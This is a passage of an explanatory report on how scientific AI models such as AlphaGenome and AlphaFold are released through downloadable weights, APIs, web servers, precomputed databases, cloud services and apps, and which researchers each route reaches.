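# Releasing AI models for science: public APIs, custom interfaces and consumer apps, and who can use them

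## Ways to release a scientific AI model

A scientific AI model is a computer program that learns patterns from measurements and then predicts results that nobody has measured, such as the shape of a protein, the effect of a change in DNA or next week's weather. Training one takes specialist staff and expensive hardware, and most people who could use it work outside the laboratory that built it. A laboratory that wants outsiders to benefit has to choose a release route, which is the way they get access to the model. It can publish the model's files, let people query the model over the internet, offer a search page for predictions it has already calculated, sell the model through a cloud company, or build it into an assistant or a phone app. The choice affects who can use the model, what they can do with it and how much control the laboratory keeps.

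The main example here is AlphaGenome, a model of the effects of DNA changes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory.

### What goes in and what comes out

Biologists write DNA as a string of four letters, A, C, G and T, and the human genome has about 3 billion of them. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA. The cell cuts the RNA and joins selected pieces, called exons, in a step called splicing. For many genes, the cell then uses the RNA as instructions for making a protein. A gene's expression is the amount of RNA that a cell makes from it. About 2% of the genome codes for proteins, and the rest includes the regions that control when and where genes are active. A variant is a difference from the reference sequence, the standard genome that laboratories compare against, and a single-nucleotide variant changes one letter.

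AlphaGenome takes in up to 1 million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of properties of that stretch (Google DeepMind, 2025). To assess a variant, the software compares its predictions for the sequence with the reference letter and with the changed letter. Google DeepMind's *Quick start*, a tutorial for new users, works through a change from A to C at position 36,201,698 of chromosome 22. In colon tissue, the model predicts that the C lowers the expression of the gene APOL4 and makes cells skip one of its exons.

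A full scoring of the same variant gives a number for each of 37 nearby genes on each of 667 "tracks", where a track is the predicted readout of one kind of experiment in one tissue or cell type. That comes to 24,679 numbers for one changed letter, and they cover only RNA. None of them is a diagnosis, and according to the model's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, molecular predictions do not give the full picture of how a variant leads to disease. *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, by Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues, describes a newer version in which the user also specifies a tissue, cell type or cell state.

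Protein models have a different input and a more visual output. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Hemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, consists of four chains, each holding a small iron-containing molecule called heme. A researcher can type the sequences of the chains into a structure model, add the heme, and get back predicted 3D positions for the atoms. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold Server*, a web page that runs the structure model AlphaFold 3, accepts proteins, DNA, RNA, ions and ligands, which are molecules that bind to a protein. A biologist can learn something from a predicted structure just by rotating it on a screen, but would have to sort a table of 24,679 numbers first, so a variant model depends more on the interface its developer builds.

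### The parts a developer can release

A developer can release or withhold four parts of a model separately: code, training data, weights and outputs. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper by Carter and Butchello (2026) for the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains what people can do with the first three.

The code contains the model's design, so reviewers can judge the method from it, but it can't make predictions until someone trains the model. If the training data are released too, a competent user with enough computing power can build a model that performs equally well. Training can take a lot of computing power. Google DeepMind used 256 of Google's own AI chips for the first stage of AlphaGenome's training and 64 high-end graphics processors (GPUs) for the second. AlphaGenome's public training set also leaves out measurements from GTEx, a large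 collection of gene-expression data from human tissues, because of licensing restrictions. Anyone repeating the training would have to obtain those data separately.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has both the weights and the code can run the model, share it, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data. Outsiders have done this with AlphaGenome. A post by GenomicsxAI describes a community version rewritten for PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, and community software for fine-tuning.

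Outputs are the model's predictions, and they cover only the inputs that someone has already run through it. With enough outputs, a rival can also train a model to imitate the original. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* therefore count a model trained to copy AlphaGenome from its outputs as a derivative, under the same restrictions as the original.

A model's code and weights can have different licences. AlphaGenome's code is released under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use, but its weights are limited to non-commercial use. A drug company may therefore study and reuse the code but may not run the model with Google's publicly released weights.

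### The six release routes

Downloadable weights give users the most freedom but also require the most work from them. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) offers its researchers a ready-made installation of AlphaGenome, but it cannot distribute the weights, so each researcher must accept Google's terms and download five sets of them. Researchers must also reserve a machine with a high-end GPU and write a short Python script. TACC's sample script stops if it finds no GPU, because the model would run 10 to 100 times slower on an ordinary processor. Once the model works, researchers can run it as often as their hardware allows, keep their data on site and continue using the same version.

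The developer sees none of this use. Google keeps some control on paper, since its terms let it end a user's rights and require that person to delete every copy. In practice, Carter and Butchello write, once all the components are public, some version will probably always be available, and the developer cannot get it back. A deletion clause does little against someone who intends harm, though it works against a university that obeys its contracts.

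With an API (application programming interface), the user's program sends queries to a model running on the developer's computers. The user needs to program a little but does not need a GPU. Google DeepMind's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome* describes the AlphaGenome API as free for non-commercial use and suited to thousands of predictions, though probably not to more than 1 million. Each user gets a personal key. The June 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service* bars users from sharing keys, even with colleagues, and allows Google to ask them to verify their name and organization.

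Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release*, a study of access to AI systems, that the host of an API can monitor queries, limit their rate and block a user at any time. They also list drawbacks: thieves can steal API keys, sensitive inputs can leak, and the provider can change the model without notice. AlphaGenome 2 was available only through an API at its launch in November 2026, according to Toolome's *AlphaGenome 2*, an entry in a directory of biology software.

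With a web server, the user types or pastes a query into a form on a web page instead of sending it from a program. The developer's computers run the model, and the page displays the result. AlphaFold Server works this way and is free for non-commercial research. The developer has the same control as with an API and can restrict use further, because the form offers only the options the developer includes.

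A precomputed database stores a model's answers in advance. Each of the genome's 3 billion letters can change into three others, which makes about 9 billion possible single-letter variants. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) contains predictions for all of them, a petabyte of data. The free API is too slow for any user to have produced that collection. Precomputing works only when developers can list the likely questions beforehand. The Atlas doesn't cover insertions or deletions of several letters, so these need a live run of the model. A newly designed protein also needs a live run of a model, because it can't be in a database of known proteins.

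A paid cloud service lets a customer run the model on rented machines. On Google Cloud, AlphaGenome requires a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and customers pay a licence fee on top of the rental (*AlphaGenome*, Google Cloud documentation). The customer's administrators decide which employees can use the model. A paying company may use AlphaGenome for commercial work but cannot fine-tune it, so it has less freedom to alter the model than a university that downloads the weights for free.

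The sixth route is a feature inside an assistant or consumer app. The assistant or app turns a user's question into a query and presents the reply in words or pictures. *Alphagenome Tools*, from Zitnik Lab, a Harvard research group, describes one tool that lets an AI agent look up a variant in the Atlas and another that runs the live model. Users of a consumer app, such as a weather app that shows an AI forecast, may not know that a model is involved. This route always depends on one of the others, because the assistant or app must reach the model through an API, a database or a copy of the weights.

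| Route | Skills and hardware needed | What the user can do | What the developer can see, limit or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Programming; a suitable GPU, owned or rented | Run the model without query limits, fine-tune it, keep one version | Can record who downloads, but not what they do; can end the licence, but cannot recover copies |
| API | Some programming; an ordinary computer | Send many queries of the user's own design | Sees accounts and queries; can limit, screen or block them, or shut the service |
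| Web server | A browser | Enter queries by hand | As with an API; can also restrict the options on the form |
| Precomputed database | A browser; some programming for bulk use | Look up, rank and compare stored answers | Can omit entries or close the site; cannot recover answers that users have saved |
| Paid cloud service | Programming, cloud administration and a budget | Run the model at volume, including for commercial work | Knows the customer; sets the price, contract and available functions |
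| Assistant or consumer app | Ordinary language or a touchscreen | Ask a question and get an interpreted answer | The app's operator can see requests; the model's developer can cut off the app if it depends on a hosted service |

### Why an open model can be hard to use

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to generative AI: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The levels rank systems by how much the developer makes available. In a 2025 paper, Solaiman and colleagues examined who can actually use what is available.

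Openness is how much of a model is public and free to reuse, while accessibility is how many people can in practice get a useful answer from it, given their skills, hardware, money and legal position. A model can be much more open than it is accessible. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running the largest Llama 3.1, a language model whose weights Meta had published, took at least eight GPUs costing about $200,000 in total at early-2025 prices. AlphaGenome fits on a single GPU of the same class, but many university laboratories will find it harder to get someone who can write and debug the script to run it than to get the GPU.

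Suppose a clinician who studies rare diseases has a list of unexplained variants but cannot code. AlphaGenome's public weights are useless to this person. The Atlas website, which "requires zero coding skills" (Kohli and Avsec, 2026, *AlphaGenome Atlas*), can rank the variants in minutes, and would do so equally well if Google had never published the weights. Google DeepMind's *FAQs* bar the use of Atlas scores for clinical decisions, so the clinician may use them to choose which variant to investigate, but not to choose a treatment.

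A computational biologist who wants to fine-tune the model on new measurements cannot do so through a search page. A company scientist may have the skill and the GPU to run the model but no right to use the free versions. Accessibility depends on the user, so a developer who describes a model only as "open" has told readers little about who can use it.

Carter and Butchello argue that an API with oversight can both widen access and reduce misuse. Their argument is convincing for people who lack hardware or advanced skills, but weaker for researchers who need to inspect, reproduce or extend a model. They accept that such work often requires the full code, data and weights. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an easy interface also lowers the skill barrier for malicious users, so the safety of a hosted model depends on whether anyone monitors how people use it.

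### The order of decisions

A developer can make the main decisions in the order below, though a later decision may require changing an earlier one. Misuse risk is the most likely reason for such a change, and Carter and Butchello advise developers to consider it before they train the model. At the latest, developers have to assess it before they make any weights public, because that can't be undone.

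1. Who the users are. Ten groups that build their own models need something different from 10,000 biologists who want to check a variant.
2. Which interface suits them. A developer can combine several, as Google DeepMind does, or add them one at a time.
3. Which terms apply to each part. The licence has to settle commercial use, clinical use, redistribution and the training of other models.
4. What harm a malicious user could do with the model, and how much it would add to what that person can already do with other tools.
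5. Which checks follow from that risk. They range from none, through an email address or proof of affiliation, to a review of the user's project.
6. Who pays for computing, user support, legal work and maintenance, and for how long. Google charges nothing for the AlphaGenome API, but its June 2025 terms reserve the right to introduce fees with one month's notice.

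## AlphaGenome: from an API to a searchable atlas

Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome in stages between June 2025 and November 2026. University scientists who could program got an API first and the weights seven months later. By September 2026 companies could pay to run the model on Google Cloud. That month the Atlas, a searchable database of predictions, opened to researchers who don't program. In November Google DeepMind released a second version of the model, available only through the API.

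### How the model scores a variant

AlphaGenome makes 5,930 predictions for each stretch of human DNA and 1,128 for each stretch of mouse DNA, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the model (2026). The predictions cover 11 kinds of measurement, including how much RNA a gene produces, where the cell splices that RNA, how easily proteins can reach the DNA, and which distant stretches touch when the chromosome folds.

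The long input matters because a region that controls a gene can be far from it on the chromosome. Google DeepMind explained at the launch that the model's first layers detect short patterns in the DNA, later layers pass information between all positions in the input, and the last layers turn the result into predictions for each kind of measurement.

A variant's score measures the gap between the model's two runs, on the reference sequence and on the altered one. For gene expression, it is a log-fold change:

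score = log (predicted expression with the variant ÷ predicted expression without it)

A score of 0 means no predicted change, and a negative score means the variant lowers expression. Splicing and the other measurements have their own formulas, but all compare the same two runs.

In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, the *Nature* paper that describes the model, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) tried this on mutations from T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia, a blood cancer. In one of them, the letters ACG replace a single C near the gene TAL1 on chromosome 1. AlphaGenome predicted that chemical marks typical of active DNA would increase at the mutation, repressive marks would decrease near the start of the gene, and the cell would make more TAL1 RNA. Laboratory studies had already found that the mutation creates a new enhancer, a stretch of DNA that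 boosts a gene's activity. The model reproduced a known mechanism, so this was a fair test of it but not a new discovery. The model had no data on the exact cell type in which this cancer starts, so the team used the closest available match, an early type of blood cell.

AlphaGenome matched or beat the strongest outside models in 25 of 26 evaluations of predicting variant effects, according to Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues. A model can outperform others and still make many mistakes. Google DeepMind's Hugging Face page lists a test of predicting whether variants raise or lower gene expression. AlphaGenome's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the measured effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. That was 25.5% better than Borzoi, the best earlier model. In one splicing experiment, AlphaGenome did 5.7% worse than Pangolin, a model built only for splicing.

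### Who gained access at each stage

The API opened on June 25, 2025, as a free preview for non-commercial research. A university scientist with some Python and an ordinary laptop could use a model that would otherwise need a high-end GPU. Companies could not use it, and neither could biologists who don't program. Scientists who wanted to adapt the model to their own measurements had to wait, because Google DeepMind said only that it planned to release the model itself.

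The better-supported figure for the API's early use is about a million requests a day, though some accounts give a million as the total. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026) gave DeepMind's numbers as more than 3,000 scientists and about 1 million requests per day. Particle.news' *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGenome, an AI That Predicts Gene Regulation* gives the same daily rate and adds that the users came from 160 countries. Both reports rely on DeepMind, so they do not confirm each other. But the daily figure is also more plausible, because a million requests in total would be about 330 per scientist over seven months, and a single study of 5,000 variants needs many more than that.

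The weights became public on January 28, 2026, the day the *Nature* paper appeared. University groups with a suitable GPU could then fine-tune the model and check its behavior independently. In GenomicsxAI's *Porting AlphaGenome to PyTorch*, outside developers report that their rewritten version closely matched the original code's results on the TAL1 mutation. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* still bar commercial organizations from using the weights, even for non-commercial work.

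Companies could get the model through Model Garden, Google Cloud's catalogue of AI models, by the time Google DeepMind announced the Atlas on September 8, 2026. This suited drug companies with the budget and staff to operate cloud software. It did not help biologists who could not program, whether at a company or a university.

The Atlas, with its search page, was for them. It has an average of about 27,000 predictions for each of 9 billion single-letter variants (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion*). It also maps more than 2,500 recurring short DNA sequences, many of them places where proteins attach to switch genes on or off. Programmers can query the same data through the API.

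Companies had to wait again, since Google DeepMind promised commercial access to the Atlas only "soon". Even Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, would need a commercial licence, according to Kahn. Anyone can use AlphaFold's database of protein structures for free, as Randolph and Hall (2026) point out in *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases*, so drugmakers face stricter terms for DNA than for proteins.

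About 9,000 researchers had used the API by the time the Atlas opened, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s AlphaGenome Atlas maps all 9 billion possible human DNA changes* (2026). The outlet attributes the low number to the need to code. That is surely part of the reason, but the number had tripled since January even though users still needed to code. The ban on commercial use excluded another large group, and many biologists have no variants to study.

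Ewan Birney, director of the European Bioinformatics Institute, said in a statement quoted by Kahn that the institute is working to add the Atlas's summary score to the Variant Effect Predictor, its widely used program for annotating variants. Geneticists who already use the program would then see the score as another column in their results table, without visiting Google's page.

Google DeepMind launched AlphaGenome 2 on November 11, 2026. Unlike the first model, which predicts all its tracks at once, it makes predictions only for the tissue or cells that the user names, which helps it tell closely related cells apart. PyTorchKR, a Korean community of PyTorch users, summarizes a test on immune cells in which the model had to pick out the variants that cause changes in gene expression. With the cutoff set so that 90% of its picks were correct, AlphaGenome 2 found 30% of these variants, compared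 with 16% for the first model after fine-tuning on similar data.

Non-commercial users can run AlphaGenome 2 free through the API, and companies can apply for a private preview. Its weights are not public, and Toolome still listed them as unreleased on November 17. According to PyTorchKR, Google DeepMind plans to release them with the source code after the formal paper comes out. For now, users cannot fine-tune the model, and hospitals that must keep patient data on site cannot use it on that data.

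The new version also made the Atlas slightly out of date, because its predictions come from the first model. Google DeepMind recommends AlphaGenome 2 for new analyses and the first model for reproducing published results or scoring a variant in every tissue at once. Gayoso and colleagues have stored scores from the new model for nearly 7 million variants that are common or linked to human traits, less than 0.1% of the number in the Atlas. API users get an improved model on the day it launches, while Atlas users have to wait until someone repeats the whole calculation.

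### One variant, 5,000 variants and 9 billion

A university geneticist with one suspicious variant from a family with a rare disease can use any of the routes, but the Atlas page is the quickest because it needs no setup. A geneticist who wants to choose the cell type and plot the predictions can do so with a short script and the API. Several published studies have worked at this scale. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis*, a study of an inflammatory disease of the spine, used AlphaGenome on five variants. In *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation*, researchers studied the gene behind the Rh-positive blood type. They ran the model from a notebook in their browser, scored variants by log-fold change in one cell line, and tested the predictions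 in the laboratory.

Now suppose the geneticist has 5,000 variants from a group of patients. Google DeepMind said at the launch that AlphaGenome can score a variant in a second. At that speed, 5,000 variants would take about 83 minutes. The API is best suited to jobs of this size. Downloaded weights would work equally well, but setting them up could take longer than the run. With the Atlas, the geneticist could look up the variants in a file of stored scores without running the model.

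At one variant per second, a single GPU would take about 285 years to study all 9 billion possible variants, and 1,000 GPUs would take more than three months. The API isn't suited to the job either, because Google DeepMind suggests a limit of 1 million predictions, and this would require 9,000 times as many. Even if one user could make all of the million requests a day that the service was handling in January 2026, the job would take almost 25 years. The variants in one person's genome would also exceed the suggested limit, since a genome typically differs from the reference at 4 to 5 million places.

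| Route | One variant | 5,000 variants | All 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| API, first model | A short script | About 83 minutes, or longer when demand is high | 9,000 times the advised maximum |
| Weights on one GPU | Works, but setup takes longer than the run | About 83 minutes | About 285 years |
| Google Cloud, for companies | Works, but costs money and effort to set up | About 83 minutes on one GPU | More than three months on 1,000 GPUs |
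| Atlas | A search in a browser | Look up through the API or a downloaded file | Already calculated |
| API, AlphaGenome 2 | A short script for each cell type | 5,000 predictions for each cell type | Far beyond the advised maximum |

The geneticist can work with the whole genome without downloading the full petabyte. Switzerland Omics (2026), in a review of the Atlas, lists three smaller files for download. The first, at 88.5 gigabytes, holds the summary score for every single-letter variant and fits on an ordinary external drive. The second, at 20.6 gigabytes, holds splicing scores, and the third, at 283.9 gigabytes, breaks down each summary score by cause. Together they contain less than 0.04% of the data in the Atlas. They are enough to rank variants, but not to see what each one does in a particular tissue, such as the liver or the brain.

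Jonathan Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, told Randolph and Hall that the Atlas could simplify his laboratory's work because "we literally can just look up everything." The Atlas covers every single-letter change to the reference genome, but geneticists also have to deal with other kinds of changes.

### Questions that need a live model

The Atlas covers only some insertions and deletions. The team scored more than 100 million found in large population databases, including UK Biobank, a British research project that holds genetic and health data on volunteers. No database could hold every possible insertion, because about 1.4 million different sequences of one to ten letters could be inserted at each position in the genome. The leukemia mutation near TAL1, which replaces one letter with three, arises in tumors, so a database of inherited variants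 may well lack it, but the API can score it directly.

The Atlas also lacks combinations of variants. Each entry compares one change with the reference genome, but people carry many changes at once. There are too many possible pairs to store, since each variant has about 3 million possible partners within a million-letter stretch. Suppose one variant creates a false splice site and a second variant a few letters away destroys it. Adding the two stored scores would suggest serious damage where there may be none. With a live model, a researcher can run a sequence that contains both changes. The result is still somewhat uncertain, because Google DeepMind has not designed or validated AlphaGenome for personal genomes, in which many variants act together.

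A table of changes to the human genome also won't contain synthetic DNA, such as a switch that a biologist designs to turn on a gene in nerve cells but not in muscle. The API accepts any sequence of the right length, but Google DeepMind warns that it has not benchmarked the models on synthetic DNA, on large rearrangements or on species other than humans and mice. Users will still get predictions for these inputs, but they should test those predictions in the laboratory before relying on them.

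The Atlas also can't use a researcher's own cell data, and it covers only a fixed list of tissues and cell types. This was a drawback in the leukemia study, where the team had to use the closest available cell type. AlphaGenome 2 partly solves the problem. A user can supply RNA measurements from up to 256 individual human cells, and the model will predict the effects of variants in cells of that kind without retraining. It may fail if the cells are very different from those in its training data. The model also predicts measurements that nobody has made in a given cell type. Google DeepMind labels the least certain of these "exploratory" and tells users to treat them as hypotheses.

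### The AVI score

Most users of a search page will not read 27,000 predictions per variant, so the Atlas gives each variant a single AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score, which ranks variants by how much they are likely to matter.

A separate, much smaller model calculates the score. Switzerland Omics describes its 18 inputs. Ten summarize AlphaGenome's predictions, with one number for each broad type of measurement. Four concern damage to proteins, including the output of AlphaMissense, an earlier DeepMind model for variants that change a protein. Two show how little the position has changed during evolution, which is a sign that changes there do harm. The last two simply record whether the variant is an insertion or a deletion. The model combines them like this:

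raw score = (fixed weights × inputs) + (weights chosen for this variant × inputs) + adjustments

The fixed weights are the same across the genome, while the variant-specific weights let the model rely more on splicing for one variant and on evolutionary evidence for another. The published score averages the outputs of six such models.

To train them, the team labelled variants by how common they are, not by doctors' classifications, because natural selection tends to keep harmful variants rare. A variant with a frequency below 0.1% in every ancestry group counted as "impactful", and a more common one counted as "neutral". The team also balanced the two sets of variants so that the model could not succeed only by learning which letters mutate most often.

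Switzerland Omics calls the cutoff pragmatic but somewhat arbitrary. Rarity is also only a rough guide to harm, because every new mutation starts out rare whatever its effect, so many of the "impactful" examples must have been harmless. The method can still work because harmful variants are more concentrated in the rare group, but the model learns about average tendencies rather than disease.

The last step turns the raw score into a rank:

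AVI = −10 × log₁₀ (share of single-letter variants that score at least as high)

An AVI of 10 puts a variant in the top 10%, 20 in the top 1% (about 90 million possible variants) and 30 in the top 0.1% (about 9 million). Geneticists can use the score to decide which variants to look at first, but a score of 20 does not mean a 99% chance that the variant causes disease.

The Atlas team tested AVI on patients from the GREGoR Consortium, a research group on unexplained rare diseases, whose cases doctors had already solved. AVI ranked the true cause among a patient's top 50 candidates 29.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for CADD, an older, established ranking method (Kahn). A geneticist who checked only AVI's top 50 would still have missed the cause in about 70% of cases.

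### A rare-disease case

Laura Covill and Anne O'Donnell-Luria of the Broad Institute, a biomedical research center in Massachusetts, used AVI on unsolved GREGoR cases. One patient had epileptic encephalopathy, a severe form of epilepsy that also impairs brain function. The score drew attention to a variant in DNM1, a gene that brain cells need to signal to each other.

The breakdown of the score, 69% of which came from splicing, was as useful as the score itself. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant creates a false splice site, which would make the protein 13 amino acids longer. The change affects a version of the gene's RNA that only the brain makes. This explained why an earlier RNA test had been inconclusive. Doctors had tested the patient's blood, where that segment hardly appears. Laboratory experiments confirmed the false splice site, and the team reclassified the variant as likely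 to cause disease.

The team then tested 796 variants in the same part of the gene in five cell lines. AlphaGenome's splicing score reached 0.943 on a scale where 1 means it perfectly separates variants that alter splicing from those that do not. Two older splicing models, SpliceAI and Pangolin, scored 0.940 and 0.939, according to Switzerland Omics. The experiment is strong evidence that the prediction was right, but little evidence that AlphaGenome predicts splicing better than the older tools, at least in this gene. The Atlas helped mainly by combining many kinds of evidence in one ranking and showing which kind mattered.

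### Protein levels in 54,000 people

Gareth Hawkes, a geneticist at the University of Exeter, used the Atlas on a statistical problem. A rare variant may have too few carriers to show whether it affects anything, so researchers group the rare variants in a region and test them together. If most variants in the group do nothing, they obscure the effects of the few that matter.

Hawkes studied blood levels of 2,028 proteins in up to 54,189 UK Biobank participants. He kept only the non-coding variants that AlphaGenome or AVI placed in the top 1%, then ran standard tests on these smaller groups of variants. This gave 22% more non-coding associations than the same analysis without the Atlas.

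For example, a region near the gene PLA2G7 contained 526 rare variants. Tested together, they had a p-value of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, which fell short of the study's threshold for significance. An older filter, JARVIS, narrowed the group to 33 variants with a p-value of 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹, and AVI narrowed it to four with a p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻¹³. People who carried one of the four had blood levels of the gene's protein 1.73 standard deviations lower (Switzerland Omics).

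In a second analysis, Hawkes searched hundreds of millions of non-coding variants for links to body mass index and found 19 regions worth further study. Neither the API nor a single GPU could have scored that many variants in a reasonable time, so this kind of research depends on scores calculated in advance.

Switzerland Omics, whose author has worked with such tests for almost a decade, praises the analysis but warns against overinterpreting it. A stronger association shows that the filter kept more of the variants that matter, but not that any one of them works by the mechanism AlphaGenome predicted, in the predicted cell type. AVI also includes evolutionary evidence and protein predictions, so the stronger association may not be due to AlphaGenome alone. Hawkes, Covill and O'Donnell-Luria had early access to the Atlas and co-authored the paper on it, so their results would be more convincing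 if groups without ties to DeepMind repeated them.

### How far to trust the predictions

Scientists outside DeepMind have mostly praised AlphaGenome while warning that it makes many errors. According to Gizmodo, Ben Lehner of the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genomics center, said his institute had tested it against more than half a million new experiments and found that it performs very well but is "far from perfect". Peter Koo, a computational biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called it "an engineering marvel" in an interview with Zimmer (2026) for the *New York Times*, but he and other experts said it was only one step and that much work remained.

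Many readers will compare the Atlas to AlphaFold, which is misleading. AlphaFold's structures are often accurate enough to work from directly. The Atlas is 30 times larger than AlphaFold's database but far less accurate, according to Randolph and Hall. DeepMind's head of genomics, Žiga Avsec, also cautioned reporters that the Atlas's predictions can point researchers in the right direction but should not be treated as "the universal truth" (Kahn).

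Avsec said that the model works well for variants that affect splicing or promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, but can miss those in enhancers. It also has trouble when a control region lies more than 100,000 letters from its gene. The DNM1 success involved a splicing variant, one of the model's strongest areas. A high score for a splicing variant is a good reason to start an experiment, but a geneticist should not drop an enhancer variant from the list just because it scores low, since that is weak evidence that the variant is harmless.

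Switzerland Omics proposes a harder test. Researchers would choose variants whose effects nobody knows, record AlphaGenome's prediction for each, then make the changes in living cells and measure the results. The test would check whether each variant had an effect, and the effect's size and direction. The DNM1 experiment did something similar for splicing in one short region. The Atlas covers the whole genome and hundreds of cell types and tissues, and for most of them nobody has measured how often its predictions are right.

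## Which researchers each kind of interface reaches

AlphaGenome's API reached geneticists who could program 14 months before the Atlas reached those who couldn't. Protein science has a longer record of choices about how to release models. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 2, an earlier version of its protein structure model. Biologists can now use it through a database, a browser-based notebook, public computing platforms and commercial websites, most of them built by outsiders. Economists have had five years to study who adopted it and what changed in their work.

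### Four groups of users

Bench biologists and clinicians usually know a few genes or proteins very well and may never have written a program. They need to search by a name they already use, see the answer as a picture or a short table, and find out how far to trust it. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), an economics paper on AlphaFold, describes one such case. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had spent years studying how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Her laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognized sperm. AlphaFold supplied a structure for Tmem81, a protein whose structure nobody had solved, and the team proposed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognizes Bouncer. Further experiments supported the idea.

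Some biologists need only a few protein structures and a laboratory to test the ideas those structures suggest. Downloadable weights and APIs are unsuitable for them because both require programming. Clinicians often have another problem, because a stored structure shows the usual form of a protein, not the altered form in their patient. They can see where a changed amino acid sits, but not whether the change damages the protein.

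Data analysts work with thousands of proteins at a time, so they need bulk files, an API and identifiers that match those in other databases. A web page is impractical for them because nobody can click through the roughly 20,000 human proteins. They also need warning before anything changes. According to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*, the operators supported both old and new API fields for nine months before the old ones expired on June 25, 2026. Scripts that still used the old fields after that date would have stopped working properly, although website visitors would not have noticed the change.

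Researchers who develop new methods want to change the model itself, so they need its code and weights, and preferably its training data. Even AlphaFold 2's release was incomplete for them, because Google DeepMind published the code for running the model but not for training it. An academic project called OpenFold had to write its own training code.

Researchers in any of these jobs may lack computing power or money. *Towards globally equitable bioinformatics adoption* (Magaña, Gopalasingam and colleagues, 2026) describes the obstacles they face: too few GPUs, unreliable electricity, slow internet, a shortage of trained staff, and teaching materials in a foreign language. Under these conditions, even a website that needs no GPU can be hard to use, and a cloud service has to be paid for as long as the project lasts. The paper recommends preconfigured notebooks, software that runs locally,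 offline materials, and partnerships with computing centers.

The paper's evidence comes from published studies and discussions at a meeting of educators, so it identifies the barriers but doesn't measure how many people each one stops. It is still persuasive, partly because some of its authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from a more favorable account.

| Group | Main needs | Routes that suit them | Routes that fail them |
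|---|---|---|---|
| Bench biologists and clinicians | Familiar names, pictures, a plain measure of confidence | Database page, web server, app | Weights; usually an API |
| Data analysts | Bulk files, stable identifiers, notice of changes | API, downloadable database | Web forms |
| Developers of new methods | Code, weights, training data | Full public release | Database, web server, API |
| Researchers with little computing or money | Small downloads, free computing, training, their own language | Database with offline files, free notebook, shared computing center | Paid cloud services; weights without a GPU |

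### The AlphaFold Database

Determining a protein's structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. By mid-2022, laboratories had deposited about 190,000 experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Google DeepMind used AlphaFold 2 to predict structures from sequences that were already public and put the predictions online with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI). According to Hill and Stein, the AlphaFold Database opened in July 2021 with 365,000 predictions, added 560,000 in December and grew to more than 200 million in July 2022.

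Bench biologists can search the AlphaFold database's website and rotate a structure in a 3D viewer. Analysts can fetch the same predictions through an API, by FTP (an older system for transferring files) or from Google Cloud, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bordin, 2026). The latest update redesigned the page for each protein and added isoforms, different versions of a protein that a single gene can produce. It also added the alignments of related sequences used to make the predictions. These alignments are more useful to method developers than to most bench biologists. Other biology databases show the predictions on their own pages, so some people use them without visiting the AlphaFold site.

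AlphaFold gives every amino acid in a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100. Non-specialists depend on this score because they can't judge a structure from its coordinates. Scientists often treat a score above 70 as comparable to experimental accuracy, but a high score doesn't guarantee that accuracy. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures in which roughly 10% of the amino acids with very high scores were in meaningfully wrong positions.

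The database typically shows each protein only in its default state, but many proteins change shape when they bind a drug, a metal ion or another protein. A chemist designing a drug may need the changed shape. Experiments can capture a protein under chosen conditions, which is one reason laboratories still run them.

Until 2026 the database also had no complexes, which are groups of proteins that fit together. EMBL-EBI announced their addition in *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold Database* (2026). The 1.7 million complexes in the main collection cover 20 of the most studied species and the bacteria on the World Health Organization's priority list, according to Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database*. Someone who studies an obscure plant or parasite may still find only single proteins.

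Stored predictions also go out of date. UniProt, the main public catalogue of protein sequences, publishes a new release every two months, and some of its sequences change. Other scientists built AlphaSync, a database that recalculates the affected structures. Clinical Laboratory International reports that each update should take one or two weeks, and that AlphaSync has a search page and an API. EMBL-EBI says in *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets* that it now accepts specialists' large sets of predictions for organisms with few known sequences.

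### ColabFold

A biologist who has just designed a protein, or wants to test an unusual pair of proteins, needs to run the model. ColabFold lets them do this in a browser. Milot Mirdita, Martin Steinegger, Sergey Ovchinnikov and other academic scientists released it in 2021, within weeks of AlphaFold 2's code.

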